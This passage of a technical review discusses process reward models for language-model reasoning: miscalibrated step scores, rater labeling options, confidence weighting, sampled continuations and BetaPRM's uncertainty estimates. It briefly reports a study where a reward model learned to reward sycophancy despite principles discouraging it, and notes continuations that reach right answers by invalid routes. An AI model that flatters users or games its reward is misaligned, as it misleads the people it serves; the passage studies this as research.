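In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared a leading process reward model's scores with the observed success rates when each of six models continued the solutions. On a standard set of math problems, the scores were off by 0.28 on average for a small Llama model and 0.10 for a larger Qwen model. The error was larger on harder competition problems for five of the six models, but the small Llama model had the smallest error on those problems.

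Scores that are all too high can still rank prefixes correctly, so they may not harm a search, but they make a system that uses them to decide how many answers to sample stop too early. If each attempt has probability $p$ of being correct, the system needs $\ln 0.01 / \ln(1-p)$ attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, which is 2 if $p$ is 0.9 but 44 if $p$ is 0.1. With the original scores, Park and colleagues' system made about one attempt per problem instead of 64, and the small Llama model got 23% of the problems right instead of 48%. After they recalibrated the scores for that model, it got 46% right with about two-thirds of the 64 attempts. The recalibration requires sampled continuations from each model, so developers would have to repeat it after every upgrade.

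However, the current model isn't always the best one to finish the text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success. A very strong model can succeed after a good step or a useless one, and a very weak model fails after both, so neither model's success rate distinguishes the steps. The paper found that a model somewhat different from the current one, even if weaker, can provide more useful scores. Similarly, an expert rater who could rescue any opening might see little difference between good and bad ones.

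### Giving raters other ways to answer

Raters could have the option to answer "cannot tell yet." Suppose they can judge 60 of 100 pairs with 90% accuracy and would have to guess on the other 40. Forced choices would produce 100 labels, 74 of them right, while the extra option would produce 60 labels, 54 of them right. No one seems to have tested whether this improves a reward model. The model would get no training labels for the pairs that raters found undecidable, but would still have to score prefixes like those during a search. Recording these pairs as ties would be wrong, because a tie means that the rater considers the two prefixes equally good.

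Developers could instead show the undecided rater another sentence and ask again, but the label would then come late. Many readers in the word-by-word experiments also objected a few words late. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example of scores that lag one step behind the text. These scores are useless for choosing the next piece, but they can show that the previous one was a mistake. Late labels therefore help mainly if the system can delete what it has written.

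Another remedy is to ask one explicit question, such as whether the text so far contains a false claim, but in the delivery-van game new wording moved people only part of the way toward the intended criterion. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) goes further and replaces the single overall score with a list of specific qualities, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn a bias that none of them captures. One of the qualities was sycophancy, and the reward model learned to reward it even though the labels, which came from a language model, were based on written principles that discouraged it. The researchers also fitted a version that could not reward undesirable qualities. Such a list takes more work per prefix and can leave out something that matters.

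Weighting labels by the rater's confidence should reduce random error, since people repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a related signal, namely which of two preferences is stronger. Its results held up when noise mainly affected close pairs, but got worse as uniform noise increased. Weighting by confidence doesn't correct a bias that raters share, and could strengthen it if the raters who most dislike caution are also the most confident. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on graded preferences and tests the effect of annotators misjudging preference strength, but its simulated errors are equally likely to go up or down, so they don't represent raters who all lean the same way.

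Disagreement between raters can be used instead of self-reported confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better than standard ones at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, but the method needs several labels per pair.

### Finishing the text instead of asking about it

Sampling continuations avoids asking raters for a forecast, and the continuations can come from whichever model is current. It takes a lot of compute, since sampling 16 continuations after each of eight steps means generating 128 for a single solution. It also needs a way to judge the results. A computer can check a final answer in mathematics, but for ordinary advice a person or a model has to rate each completion.

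*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that such estimates can be too low, and that a continuation may reach the right answer by an invalid route. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found scores that were too high. Both errors can happen because $q^{\text{old}} - q^{\text{new}}$ is negative when the model that produced the labels is the weaker of the two and positive when it is the stronger.

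These estimates are also a poor substitute for labels on whether a step is correct. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) labeled a step correct if any of its sampled continuations succeeded. Their labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when they used a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This correction introduces the language model's own errors, and it doesn't fix the labels of correct steps from which no continuation succeeded.

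### Learning how far to trust a score

BetaPRM, the process reward model from Li and colleagues' work on learned reliability, predicts a prefix's chance of success, $\mu$, and a second number, $\kappa$, that is higher when the prediction deserves more trust. It learns both from the number of successes in 16 continuations. Together they give the uncertainty of the score:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

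If two prefixes both have a $\mu$ of 0.7, but $\kappa$ is 4 for one and 50 for the other, their uncertainties are 0.20 and 0.06. A cautious system that subtracts the uncertainty from $\mu$ would score them 0.50 and 0.64.

When used to choose the best of 16 answers, BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points over a standard process reward model. Li and colleagues also used BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates to decide when to stop sampling and which prefixes to continue again. This cut token use by up to 33.57% and slightly improved accuracy. BetaPRM was about as good as the standard model at finding wrong steps.

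A score can be useful for choosing an answer without being an accurate probability. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, on mostly the same benchmarks, BetaPRM chose slightly better answers than a standard model but predicted success rates less well. Its average Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability, was 0.225, versus 0.209 for the standard model. Qiao and colleagues' own method combines several predictions and leans toward the lower ones, which reduced the error to 0.173. Leaning low makes sense when a weaker model continues the text, but after an upgrade to a stronger model, it would further lower scores that are already too low.

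The training labels in these experiments came from sampled continuations. Developers could train the same kind of model on human labels by replacing the 16 continuations with 16 raters and counting how many prefer a prefix. But if all 16 raters dislike caution, the count will be consistently low for cautious prefixes, and the model will learn to give those prefixes low scores.
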